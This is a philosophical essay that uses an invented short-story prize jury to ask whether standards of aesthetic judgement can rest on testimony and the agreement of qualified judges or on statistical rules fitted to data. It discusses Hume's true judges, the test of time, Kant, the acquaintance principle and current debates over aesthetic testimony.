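# Whether a standard of judgement can rest on testimony and agreement, or must be derived from data

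## What is being asked, and the terms used

A standard of judgement is whatever makes some verdicts correct, or better founded, and others not. A verdict is a judgement that a particular thing is good or bad, or that it is better or worse than another. People seldom argue about the standard when an instrument measures the quality being judged, as a kitchen scale measures weight. But no instrument can show which of two short stories is better written, or which of two research ideas deserves a year of work. People still award prizes and grants on such judgements, and most of them believe that some are better than others. Philosophers have looked for the standard in the agreement of qualified people, in first-hand experience and in training within a practice. Others have looked for it in formulas fitted to data, or in acceptance by the people it governs.

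In an invented case, a small prize for short stories draws about four hundred entries a year. Five jurors have read the entries for a decade, and a newcomer who has never judged fiction now joins them. The prize office keeps every old entry, every juror's score and the list of winners. It also sells the shortlisted stories as cheap pamphlets and records the sales of each. The newcomer has to learn to tell good entries from bad. She could adopt the other jurors' verdicts. She could read alongside them for a few seasons and argue with them about the entries. She could ignore them, read every entry and trust her own response. Or she could use the archive to fit a rule to past winners or to sales.

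### Verdicts, rules and abilities

The simplest thing a colleague can pass on to her is a single verdict, such as that the story about the ferry is the best in the box. This takes a few seconds and she can use it at once, but it applies only to the ferry story, so it doesn't help her judge the next box.

A rule would cover stories that nobody has read yet. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume hoped for a rule that would reconcile people's sentiments, or at least for a decision between them. Kant called such a rule a principle of taste, and Hopkins (2011) gives its logical form in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*: everything with some feature F also has, or in a weaker version tends to have, some aesthetic feature G. The newcomer could use such a principle to deduce that a story with F also has G, without consulting her own response.

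Philosophers dispute whether any such principles exist. Even if they do, applying them may already require judgement. Francis Hutcheson, writing in the 1720s, took beautiful objects to be those with an appropriate ratio of uniformity to variety. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) points out, it is unclear whether someone who lacked aesthetic judgement could tell when the ratio was appropriate. Similarly, only a person who can already judge endings can apply the rule "Prefer an ending that the story has earned". By contrast, a clerk or a computer could apply "Prefer stories under three thousand words". A rule that anyone can apply must mention only things that one can count or look up, and whether any such rule tracks good writing is an open question.

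The newcomer will also need the ability to judge if she is ever to read alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out Gilbert Ryle's arguments that abilities and truths are taught differently. "Truths can be imparted," he wrote in 1949, "procedures can only be inculcated." We learn a fact more or less at once, but we learn how to do something gradually. Ryle also adapted a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to show that accumulating truths does not produce an ability. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still fails to see it, and adding more truths of the same kind won't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule means being able to act in accordance with it. By that test, a newcomer who can recite everything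 her colleagues believe about endings may not yet know any of their rules.

Intellectualists, among them Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, don't accept so wide a gap. They hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth about some way of doing it, though they often add that one must grasp this truth in a distinctively practical way. A single sentence can clearly convey some know-how. Peet's *Testimonial Knowledge-How* describes a tourist who asks a passer-by where a composer's house is, hears that it is the red one on Bond Street, and then knows how to find it.

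Another of Peet's examples is closer to a jury's work. At a figure-skating competition, a spectator's companion points out a jump and tells her that this is how one does a triple salchow. She still cannot do one, but she can now recognise one done properly. Peet uses the case to show what telling fails to convey, but recognising is most of a juror's job, so the spectator has acquired roughly what the newcomer wants. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a good story, unlike a triple salchow, has no agreed definition. Probably not everything useful in such conversations is a matter of belief, either. Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, observes that people learn a great deal from one another without simply accepting what they hear as true. A juror who suggests reading the dialogue aloud, for example, may change how the newcomer reads without giving her any new opinion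 about the story.

### Testimony and consent

Testimony, in the broad sense that writers on art mostly use, is an assertion that something is so, which a hearer may then come to believe. In pure testimony, the hearer believes the claim because the speaker makes it, independently of any evidence the speaker offers for it. A juror who calls the ferry story excellent and stops there has given pure testimony. If the juror also mentions the lie that the narrator tells on the second page, the newcomer can check that against the text, and the testimony is no longer pure.

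The newcomer can defer to a colleague without being credulous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic testimony, she still counts as deferring if she looks into the colleague's track record or honesty, but not if she tries to verify the verdict itself, most obviously by reading the story. The subject of the claim also matters. Fileva (2023) explains in *My Delicate Taste* that the testimony philosophers find troubling is about an object's aesthetic worth. Nobody minds if the newcomer takes a colleague's word that the ferry story is nine pages long.

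"Consent" has two senses, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. Suppose that all five jurors, reading alone, put the ferry story first. The newcomer may take their agreement as a sign that the story is good, much as she would take five matching thermometers as a sign of the temperature. This is consent as evidence. Now suppose that every entrant signs a form accepting the jury's decision as final. This is consent as authority, in which people's acceptance of a standard entitles it to govern them. The signatures bear on whether the jury is entitled to decide, but they don't show that it has good taste. A jury can have poor taste even though the writers knowingly accepted it, or excellent taste even though it ranks writers who never agreed to take part.

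Hopkins ends his paper by asking why a norm against taking aesthetic beliefs from other people, if our practice contains one, binds anyone. In ethics he finds at least some material for an answer, such as the Kantian idea that a moral norm binds only people who can understand it as a law they give themselves. He finds much less to work with in aesthetics.

### What a verdict can be checked against

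A criterion is an outcome that is recorded separately from a verdict and can be used to score it. Everyday testimony usually has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says he has a new puppy. A listener can visit to check, and after enough visits will know how far to trust him about pets. The newcomer's case has no obvious equivalent of the visit. She can read the ferry story herself, but that only adds her own verdict. If it matches her colleague's, she learns that they have similar taste, but not whether that taste is good.

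The sales figures look more promising, because the office records them separately from the scores. They are therefore a criterion, but deciding what they are a criterion of takes further judgement. They show which pamphlets people bought, and a juror could fairly object that buyers respond to the title and the season. No amount of further sales data would answer that objection. The list of past winners is not a criterion at all, because it only records the jury's own verdicts.

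A statistical standard is a rule for judging new cases, fitted to recorded cases and their outcomes. The newcomer could fit one to either column of the archive, sales or wins. A rule fitted to sales estimates how many copies a new story would sell, but the office has sales figures only for stories that the jury shortlisted, and the rejected ones might have sold very differently. A rule fitted to wins estimates which story the jury would have picked, so it reflects any prejudices the jurors had as well as their skill.

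### When a verdict is a piece of data

A juror's old score sheet is both testimony and data, so the newcomer is not choosing between the two. The sheet records what a practised reader thought of a story, and it is also a row in a table. The choice that matters is whether she treats it as a reason offered by a competent person or as a signal to be predicted.

Edward Craig drew a version of this distinction in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), where he separated informants from mere sources of information. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, develops the idea through a series of cases. If a friend comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, or mutters to himself that he forgot the sun cream, one gathers that the afternoon was sunny. Even if he says so to a companion while one listens from upstairs, Fricker holds, he is an informant to the companion and only a source of information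 to the listener. The difference shows when the information is wrong. Kant's neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock, and if he overslept they might be late, but he would not have let them down. If a neighbour asked him the time and he answered from a watch he knew to be unreliable, the neighbour would have a grievance.

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues from such cases that a person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives the hearer a reason of an essentially different kind from ordinary evidence. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, grants that the reason is distinctive but sees no cause to deny that it is evidence. Jennifer Lackey objects to the view that a hearer's belief is better supported because the speaker was addressing her. If two people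 know equally much about a speaker and hear the same words, one in conversation and the other by eavesdropping, it is hard to see why the eavesdropper's belief should be any worse off. On Graham's reading, Moran can agree, because anyone who knows that the speaker has taken on an obligation can reason from that fact. Hume, in an earlier account quoted in the Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology*, traced all reliance on testimony to the observation that facts usually conform to what witnesses report. If he is right, a trusted informant's word is ordinary evidence, backed by a record of accuracy.

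The eavesdropper case seems to show that being addressed adds little support to a belief. But it does not affect the difference between two ways of using a person's word, which is all the newcomer needs. She is a sort of eavesdropper herself, since the jurors wrote their scores for the prize office years before she arrived. She can still treat an old score as an informant's word by taking it as a claim about the story that might be mistaken, and asking whether the juror was competent, honest and paying attention.

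If she treats the score as a signal, the juror need not be competent. A juror whose favourites reliably fail to sell is worthless as an adviser on sales but excellent for forecasting them, because she can bet the other way. If she instead wants to predict the scores themselves, as engineers do when they train machines on recorded human choices, every gap between the rule's output and the juror's score counts as an error in the rule, so she cannot discover within that exercise that the juror was wrong.

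### What would make a verdict correct

Whether that is a serious loss depends on whether there was anything for the juror to be wrong about. Realists about value say there was. They hold that the ferry story's merit does not depend on who is judging it, and that a verdict is correct when it matches that merit. On this view, all five jurors and everyone who bought the pamphlet could be mistaken, and the archive would be fallible evidence of merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most participants in the debate over aesthetic testimony accept that there are aesthetic truths and that a significant share of them do not vary from speaker to speaker.

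Relativists accept that verdicts can be true, but only relative to the standard of some group. The newcomer therefore has to settle whose standard the prize exists to apply. If it is this jury's, the archive comes close to recording that standard, apart from the jurors' mistakes. Crude relativism does not easily explain why people give reasons for their verdicts or credit some judges with expertise, and more careful relativists try to account for both. Aaron Meskin has also argued, against relativists who distrust testimony about art, that people who share a standard ought to be able to rely on each other's word.

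Expressivists hold that calling the ferry story excellent expresses a favourable attitude towards it, whereas realists hold that it describes the story. In the simplest version of expressivism, such a judgement states no fact, and no verdict is correct. Later expressivists, most prominently Simon Blackburn, have tried to make room for talk of truth and knowledge, so that one can sincerely call a verdict correct without assuming a separate realm of value that it must match. Other people's attitudes may still bear on one's own. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist about ethics, holds that when conditions are right and someone else finds a norm independently credible, one must count that in favour of accepting it oneself.

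Error theorists agree with realists that verdicts purport to state facts, but they think there are no such facts, so every verdict is false. Hopkins argues that if this is a good reason to stop listening to the other jurors, it is an equally good reason to stop reading the entries. There is no point in reading them oneself if doing so achieves nothing, and if it achieves something, the error theorist must explain why one person could not pass that benefit on to another by telling them.

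## Hume's answer: the agreement of qualified judges

Hume thought that beauty is something people feel, not a quality they find in objects. He also thought that some people's verdicts on books are better than other people's. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he tried to hold both positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul from a planned volume, and his publisher told him that the remainder was too slim to print and sell. He wrote the essay on taste in a hurry to fill the gap. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred corrections, mostly to the punctuation, and never changed the argument.

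### From feelings to rules

Hume first sets out the argument that there is no standard of taste. If a thousand readers respond to a poem in a thousand ways, none of them is mistaken, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Opinions do refer to something beyond themselves, so among a thousand different opinions on one subject only one is true. On this view, looking for the poem's real beauty would be like looking for the real sweetness of a food that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another. Common sense seems to agree, as in the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes.

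In practice, though, people don't treat all tastes as equal. Hume says that anyone who put John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People accept that tastes are equal when two works are close in quality, but not when they are far apart. Hume thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, yet many readers today would put Bunyan higher. This doesn't refute his argument, which requires only some clear cases, but it shows that a verdict can seem certain and still not last.

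Hume denies that anyone can deduce the rules of good writing by reason alone. He calls the rules of art "general observations" about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, and thinks they must be dropped when observations contradict them. His example is Ariosto, an Italian poet who mixed the comic with the serious and kept interrupting his own stories. Hume thinks readers enjoy Ariosto for his lively invention, despite the interruptions. But if readers turned out to enjoy the interruptions, he would drop the rule against them, because he thinks nothing that pleases can be a fault.

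Hume counts a reader's response as an observation only if the reader is calm and attentive, much as an experiment counts only if the apparatus is set up properly. We wouldn't trust a man with a fever to judge how food tastes. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's real colour, even if we believe that colours exist only in the mind. Hume thinks that broad agreement among people in a sound state can give us an idea of perfect beauty in the same way.

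It is hard to be sure that any one reader is in that state, so Hume relies on how works have been received over a long time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day. Fashion can make a bad poet popular for a while, and envy can keep a good one from being recognized, but foreigners and later generations have little reason to share either. Hume takes the agreement of many ages as evidence that certain works suit something common in human nature. Later writers call this the test of time.

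### The key and the thong

If human nature is so uniform, the amount of disagreement needs explaining. Hume's explanation is that most people perceive works of art poorly, and he illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. One calls it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also calls it good, apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume calls this ability delicacy of taste: the organs are so fine that nothing escapes them, and so exact that they perceive every ingredient. (Real wine judges have done less well when researchers tested them.)

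The key in the barrel is a criterion because the drinkers found it independently of anyone's verdict. A poem contains no such object, so Hume substitutes a rule that the bad critic already accepts. The good critic states the rule and gives examples in which the bad critic feels its effect. These work best when the relevant quality is strong and stands alone. The good critic then shows that the disputed work has the same quality in a smaller amount, mixed with others. If the bad critic felt nothing there, he has to conclude that he lacks delicacy. Suppose a juror on the short-story prize agrees that a famous story suffers because its narrator explains every joke. If a colleague then shows her a place where the ferry story does this, and she had missed it, she has some reason to think her colleague is the closer reader.

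Christopher MacLachlan's *Hume and the Standard of Taste* finds the comparison with the key odd. Sancho's kinsmen were in a minority, and a physical object proved them right. A critic who appeals to an "avowed" rule is appealing to what people generally accept, so the majority decides after all. Hume could answer that the opponent's own past responses show he is wrong. That seems right, but then the method detects inconsistency and would miss a blind spot that everyone shared. The key also proves that there was iron in the wine, but not that iron makes wine worse. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, argues that something must connect the flavour with the quality of the wine, and that Hume uses the rules of art to do this.

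Delicacy is one of five marks of a qualified judge, or "true judge" in Hume's phrase. The second is practice, because a person's first encounters with any kind of art produce confused feelings, which become clearer with experience. A judge should also read each important work more than once, because the first reading is hurried and showy beauties soon lose their appeal. The third mark is comparison, because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them too much. The fourth is freedom from prejudice, which requires a judge to set aside any friendship or rivalry with the author and take up the standpoint of the author's intended audience. The fifth is good sense, which a judge needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose.

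Hume thinks that few people have all five marks. He calls the joint verdict of those who do, wherever they are found, "the true standard of taste and beauty".

### How taste spreads, and where agreement stops

Hume thinks that although only a few people can apply the standard, many who have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. Each person won over then wins over others. Prejudice may win for a time, but he believes that prejudiced people never unite behind a single rival to the real genius. He therefore expects poets' reputations to be steadier than philosophers'. Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes may each give way to another, while Terence and Virgil keep their admirers.

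In Hume's account, the people a critic wins over notice what the critic points out and then feel the pleasure themselves, so they don't rely on testimony alone. This is compatible even with the view of Kant, who read Hume's essay in translation and denied that praise from a hundred people could ground one's own judgement of a work.

Hume doesn't expect complete agreement, even among good judges. Their tastes can differ, through no fault of their own, because of their temperaments and the manners and opinions of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. One reader can't bear blemishes, while another forgives twenty of them for one splendid passage. Hume says that we choose favourite authors as we choose friends, and that no standard can settle such preferences. A critic goes wrong only by condemning every kind of writing except the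 one he likes. Because customs had changed, Hume's contemporaries had to make an effort to enjoy ancient poems in which princesses carry water from the spring, but he didn't count that against the poems.

Hume is much less tolerant about morals. If a poet describes vicious conduct without marking it as wrong, Hume counts this as a real defect in the poem, and he sometimes finds it even in Homer. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that a judge adopt the standpoint of the original audience, since Homer's first listeners presumably shared Homer's morals. A critic who refuses to enter into their sentiments seems prejudiced under that demand, even though Hume's remarks on morals seem to justify the refusal on principle.

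### The circle of judges and works

The best-known objection to Hume's answer is that it is circular. Hume identifies good works by the approval of good judges, but if we can recognise good judges only by their approval of good works, we have learned nothing about either. Hume himself asks where such critics can be found and how to tell them from pretenders, and he admits that the questions are embarrassing. He replies that they are questions of fact, not of sentiment. People may disagree about whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice, but they can argue from evidence, as they do about other facts.

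This is a good reply for most of the five marks. The prize office can find out how many stories a juror has read, or whether she is an entrant's sister, without first deciding which stories are good. Peter Kivy, whose 1967 article set the terms of the modern debate, thought practice and comparison were still open to the charge, because they seem to require practice on good works. Windsor answers that a judge only needs to have read enough works of enough different kinds, including bad ones.

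Delicacy is harder to test. The judge must notice the details that make a work better or worse, not just a lot of details, and it seems that only someone with taste could say which those are. Kivy suggested that we could infer delicacy of taste from a person's general emotional sensitivity. But Windsor points out that Hume advised emotionally sensitive people to cultivate a delicate taste as a remedy for their sorrows, which suggests that he did not expect them to have it already.

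Windsor's own way out of the circle is the test of time. We can identify some great works by how widely and how long people have approved of them, without knowing who the good judges are. We can then draw rules from those works and use the rules to find people with delicacy. In Windsor's example, two friends at the National Gallery disagree about which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* the receding hand of a disciple with outstretched arms is too large, and the other realises that he had missed it. After several such episodes, the second friend would do well to admit that the first has the more delicate taste. The evidence is defeasible, since the same disproportion might not be a fault in a cubist painting.

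This works only if the test of time does not depend on the judges, and Hume's account of converts suggests that it might. If works become famous because people of taste persuade everyone else, centuries of consent may partly reflect a few early verdicts. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, reads Hume this way, with universal approval beginning from the true judges. James Noxon accepted the circle as a description of history, in which connoisseurs preserve the great works and earn their standing by appreciating those same works. Windsor objects that a history of how taste develops can't justify calling one person's taste better than another's.

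Windsor's defence is that it doesn't matter who starts the approval, as long as it becomes general and lasts. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and historians usually credit the critic Roberto Longhi with his rediscovery in the twentieth. If the public came to see what Longhi saw, their approval counts. I accept this defence where people really did look and feel the pleasure themselves.

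The defence is much weaker where they merely repeated the praise, and historical records seldom show whether they did. Statisticians who estimate judges' competence from their agreement face the same difficulty.

The test is also one-sided. In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson accepts that lasting approval is good evidence of merit but denies that its absence is evidence of anything. Some works were lost or destroyed before later critics could see them, and critics systematically undervalued others because of the artist's sex, race or class. A prize jury could therefore learn very little from the fact that a story hasn't lasted.

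Kivy also worried that Hume may only have moved the value judgement back a step, because to say that a critic has good sense is to praise him as well as to describe him. To explain why these five traits are the right ones, Hume appeals to universal agreement again, and Windsor doubts that it exists. Some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, and the American critic Clement Greenberg refused to practise with a painting before giving his verdict. Windsor suggests that Hume should give up the single human standard and allow many "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own marks of a good critic. Admirers of Ogilby would still be wrong by the standards of English epic poetry, but Hume could no longer say that someone who cares nothing for that whole world has worse taste, only that he has different taste.

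### Rules or verdicts

Hume's title refers to one standard, but he seems to offer two, the rules of art and the joint verdict of the judges. Jeffrey Wieand argued that the rules are the real standard, because judges can be wrong, and that the judges are a practical guide to the rules. Shelley thinks that Hume prefers rules but has more confidence in verdicts. Unlike a verdict, which settles one dispute, a rule can settle every dispute in which the same quality appears. But Hume explains how to find the rules and does not search for them, while he describes the marks of a judge in detail.

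Windsor reverses this by treating the rules as evidence of who the qualified judges are, and the judges as the standard. A rule can show that the hand in a painting is too big, but not how good the whole painting is. This seems closer to how juries work. Five jurors could agree on every fault in two stories and still have to decide which is better.

Hume asks for a joint verdict, even though one true judge ought to be enough. Shelley's explanation starts from blameless differences, such as differences in temperament. If two readers disagree and a true judge sides with one of them, the judge may only share her temperament. This becomes less likely as more true judges side with her. But a single dissenting true judge would show that the difference was blameless, so a conclusive verdict would need the agreement of every true judge, including those not yet born.

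Shelley reads Hume's true judge as someone who never makes a mistake, so no living person is one. He supports this reading with Hume's change to the wine story from Cervantes. In Cervantes, the kinsmen only report the flavours of iron and leather. In Hume's version, each says the wine would be good without the one taint he has noticed, so each is partly wrong. Hume then faces a dilemma, because real critics make mistakes and disagree, and ideal critics never give a verdict that anyone can consult. Shelley concludes that Hume has shown that we believe in a standard, since we all prefer some critics to others, but has not supplied one. Other scholars, including Stephanie Ross, argue that Hume must have meant real people.

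The dilemma is less damaging if Hume's aim was modest. He says it is enough to have proved that people's tastes are not on an equal footing. This requires only that some critics be better than others. The prize office can then prefer a juror who comes closer to having the five marks, even if it finds none who has them perfectly.

In *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, Galgut (2012) defends Hume by comparing his critics to judges in certain common-law traditions, where courts treat earlier decisions as precedents and general rules grow out of the accumulated decisions. Rules and verdicts need not compete on this model, because the verdicts largely make the rules. Windsor objects that the circle then returns, because if the judges make the rules, we can't use the rules to find out who the judges are. Courts avoid this problem because somebody appoints the judges. Critics in general are not appointed,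 but prize jurors are, so the comparison fits a prize jury fairly well. The jury's past awards could guide its later ones as precedents do, though the jurors' appointment would not be evidence of good taste.

*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024), a paper in the *British Journal of Aesthetics*, interprets the joint verdict as the standard because the judges' verdicts encompass blameless differences, not because they converge. On this reading, if three good jurors prefer the spare ferry story and two prefer an ornate story about a wedding, the newcomer might conclude from the split that both are excellent and that the choice between them is a matter of temperament. This fits Hume's remarks about Ovid and Horace. It is less helpful to a jury with only one prize to give, and Hume did say that he wanted a decision "confirming one sentiment, and condemning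 another".

### Why anyone should care what the judges enjoy

Jerrold Levinson, a contemporary defender of Hume, argued in 2002 that the real problem is explaining why the ideal critics' preferences should matter to anyone else, even if we know exactly who those critics are. If a reader is happy with her thrillers, it isn't obvious why she should care that these critics, who are not much like her, get more from Proust.

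Levinson's answer relies on masterpieces. Works that have stood the test of time probably have high artistic value, and ideal critics are the people who can appreciate them fully. Their preferences therefore indicate which works offer the most rewarding experiences, including ones that a reader of thrillers could learn to have. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, summarizes Levinson's view that a work's value is roughly its capacity to give ideal critics experiences worth having for their own sake, and that anyone who seeks aesthetic value ought to develop a sensibility like theirs. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, which builds on Levinson, treats a standard simply as a means of predicting which works will please us most. The answer then depends on whether this reader would in fact come to enjoy Proust more than her thrillers if she made the effort,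 which Levinson's argument can't settle alone.

Levinson himself worried that, because ideal critics share their preferences, a person's taste would become more like everyone else's as it improved. For the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, a world in which everyone finds beauty in the same places would be a nightmare. Levinson replied in 2010 that ideal critics would still have different histories and different experiences of the same works, and could have favourites among works of equal value. Riggle points out that Levinson had defined a person's aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so differences in history or experience don't count towards it. He adds that a favourite among equals might reflect only a passing mood.

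Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that being unique matters. If someone is deciding whether to learn to love Schubert's piano sonatas or Brahms's, hearing that a person with identical taste has chosen Schubert gives them no good reason to choose Brahms. Riggle thinks people stand to lose attachment instead. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic named Oscar offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted, but he fears that accepting would weaken his ties to the works he loves, as a long journey can weaken a friendship. Riggle also quotes the painter Charles Burchfield, who wrote that the countryside around his home was all the beauty he wished for and that he did not envy the Italians their skies.

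This is a good reason for Oliver to stay as he is, but it doesn't show that Oscar's verdicts are wrong. Oliver can accept that Mozart is better than he can hear and still spend the evening listening to Radiohead. The newcomer to the prize jury has less freedom because she has agreed to judge stories by four hundred strangers, who don't share her attachments or have any reason to care about them. She therefore needs Hume's five marks whether or not they would improve her own reading.

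## Whether a verdict can be believed on another person's word

Acquiring Hume's five marks takes years, and the prize office needs a winner this season. The newcomer could save time by believing a colleague who already has them. Optimists about aesthetic testimony think she is entitled to do this, at least when the colleague is competent and honest. Pessimists think she is not entitled to judge a story's value on anyone's word, however good a judge the speaker is.

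### Two kinds of pessimism

The classic statement of pessimism is in Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Section 32 describes a young poet who is so convinced his poem is beautiful that neither the public nor his friends can talk him out of it. He changes his mind of his own accord only later, when practice has sharpened his judgement. Kant comments that taste claims autonomy, which people give up when they let the judgements of others decide their own.

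In section 33 Kant adds that if a man doesn't find a building, a view or a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it "will not force his innermost agreement". He may pretend to like it, and may even start to wonder whether he has seen enough such things to have formed his taste, but he still can't judge it beautiful. Kant held this even though he thought that anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everybody agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic testimony, he wrote almost nothing more about testimony and soon turned to arguing that rules can't prove a thing beautiful either.

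Richard Wollheim, a British philosopher of art, gave the idea its modern name in 1980. According to his acquaintance principle, judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and people cannot pass them on to one another "except within very narrow limits". Wollheim offered little argument for this because he thought everyone in the field already accepted it.

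Taken literally, the acquaintance principle is too strong. Fileva cites Brian Laetz's example of Audrey Hepburn, whose beauty anyone can see in a photograph. Defenders therefore allow substitutes that show enough of the original. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli 2023) also distinguishes a version about objects from a version about properties. Under the version about properties, a judge must have experienced the relevant quality, or one very like it, but not necessarily the object. Someone who has studied how Titian balances the twisting figures in *Diana and Actaeon* has a reasonably good sense of how he balances *Diana and Callisto*. Even under this looser version, the newcomer could not call the ferry story beautifully paced merely because a colleague said it was.

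Dominic Lopes has suggested that the controversy rests on a misreading. If "judgement" means a state of appreciation, the principle is obviously true, since nobody thinks that one can savour a painting by hearing about it. But several pessimists say they are talking about belief, and so is the newcomer, who wants to know whether she may believe that the ferry story is excellent before she has read it.

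Robert Hopkins distinguished two reasons for denying that an aesthetic verdict can be believed on another person's word. Unavailability pessimism holds that testimony never gives the hearer knowledge of aesthetic value. Unusability pessimism allows that the hearer may be in a position to know, but holds that a further norm forbids her to form the belief in this way. Courts may similarly refuse to hear a confession because the police obtained it improperly, even if it is plainly true.

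Hopkins prefers the second view, partly because it lets him accept that some critics are reliable. He has to explain what the norm is, and he considers two candidates. One is the acquaintance principle, read as a rule about which beliefs to form. The other is a requirement to grasp the aesthetic grounds for a belief before holding it. Many philosophers doubt that any such norm could exist, because they think beliefs should be judged only by evidence and truth. Alison Hills, facing the same difficulty in ethics, has considered inventing a new mental state, the "ulief", which would resemble belief but be judged by understanding.

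### Admiration at second hand

Whiting (2015), in *The Glass is Half Empty*, defends the first kind of pessimism by asking whether a belief based on testimony can support admiration. In one of his examples, Dave tells Hayley that Kelly ran a marathon in under three hours. Hayley believes him and admires Kelly, and her admiration makes sense. In another, a friend tells Harry only that Rembrandt's *Abraham's Sacrifice* is good. If Harry now admires the painting without knowing what is good about it, his admiration seems silly. Whiting's explanation is that Harry's belief is not rational, and therefore not knowledge. If it were rational, it ought to support admiration, because nothing seems a better reason for admiring a painting than its being good.

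Hayley's case counts against the reply that nobody can sensibly admire what they haven't seen, since she didn't see the race. Another possible objection is that people sensibly go to films because of good reviews. Whiting answers that they act on the belief that the critic liked the film, or that it is probably good, rather than the belief that it is good. When asked why they want to see it, they tend to say it's "supposed to be good". He accepts that testimony can justify such beliefs.

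Even a juror who has read every entry twice would be rash to claim more than that the ferry story is probably the best. A pessimist who lets the newcomer believe that much on a colleague's word has therefore granted her most of what she wanted.

Fileva objects that, by the same reasoning, nobody could rationally believe on a friend's word that a stranger is admirable unless it were also rational to start admiring the stranger on that basis. Whiting's own account of why testimony fails suggests a further reply. He borrows T. M. Scanlon's idea that calling a painting good means claiming that it has other features that give people reasons to admire it, without saying what those features are. Harry's problem might then be only that he knows these reasons exist but doesn't yet have them.

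Whiting rules this out by adding the premise that if it is in no way reasonable to hold an attitude, it cannot be reasonable to believe there is a reason for holding it. This looks false outside art. Suppose a colleague tells the newcomer that the prize office's accounts contain a surprising figure. She can reasonably believe this, though it would make no sense for her to be surprised by the figure until she hears what it is.

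### A taxi to the finish line

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen observes that people want their judgements of art to be correct, which seems to be a reason to defer to experts, yet they expect one another to reach those judgements by their own efforts. Nguyen resolves this tension by treating appreciation as something like a game. A marathon runner aims to reach the finish, but the point is the running, so taking a taxi would defeat the purpose. Nguyen thinks people likewise aim at correct verdicts because the effort of looking, listening and reconsidering is worthwhile. Riggle, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, calls this structure inverted, because in inquiry the effort often serves the true belief.

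Nguyen argues in *Art as a Shelter from Science* that people could form aesthetic judgements from testimony or inference but have made it a rule of their practice not to. On this view, the rule need not reflect anything deep about beauty. It preserves a small domain in which people still examine particular things with their own senses.

The taxi comparison works only if hearing a verdict ends the effort. A runner who takes a taxi has missed the race, but a reader who learns that the ferry story is excellent can still read it, and may read it more carefully as a result. Rebecca Wallbank and Andrew Reisner argue that accepting a verdict can prompt a person to engage with a work, especially if she has little confidence in her own taste.

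Fileva uses crosswords to raise a different difficulty. Copying the answers into a crossword would be pointless, as Nguyen's account implies, but a solver who has finished the puzzle will correct her mistakes when she sees the answers. People who have finished a novel, by contrast, often keep their opinion of it even after hearing from a better judge, and a love of solving things for themselves doesn't explain that.

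Nguyen's argument also applies much better to readers than to jurors. The four hundred entrants waiting for a result gain nothing from the newcomer's enjoyment in reaching it. She is more like a race official than a runner, and an official who wants to know the finishing order may ask a colleague who had a better view of the line.

### Verdicts without reasons

In *Aesthetic testimony, understanding and virtue*, Hills (2020) observes that people listen to art critics but usually trust them only provisionally, until they can make up their own minds. In her example, the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films of all time. Hills thinks it would be odd for Evelyn simply to take his word and become confident that the film is excellent.

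Evelyn would lack understanding, which for Hills requires grasping why a work is valuable. Hills regards this understanding as an essential part of aesthetic virtue, the orientation of a whole person towards aesthetic value in what she does, feels and thinks. So ideally, people judge works through their own understanding.

Optimists can accept nearly all of this. Aaron Meskin, one of the best known of them, grants that testimony may never supply aesthetic experience or appreciation. Understanding is better than bare belief, but that doesn't make bare belief wrong, just as the value of understanding an engine doesn't make it wrong to believe a mechanic. Hills herself says that provisional trust typically helps people develop understanding, so her fairly mild advice to Evelyn is to believe the editor for now and then watch the film.

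Errol Lord and Madeleine Ransom give a related warning that relying on testimony can stunt a learner's taste, as handing a child a calculator can stop her from learning to do sums. Both allow that testimony can also help complete beginners get started. The warning matters to the newcomer if she only borrows verdicts, because this year's verdicts won't help her judge next year's entries, which will be different.

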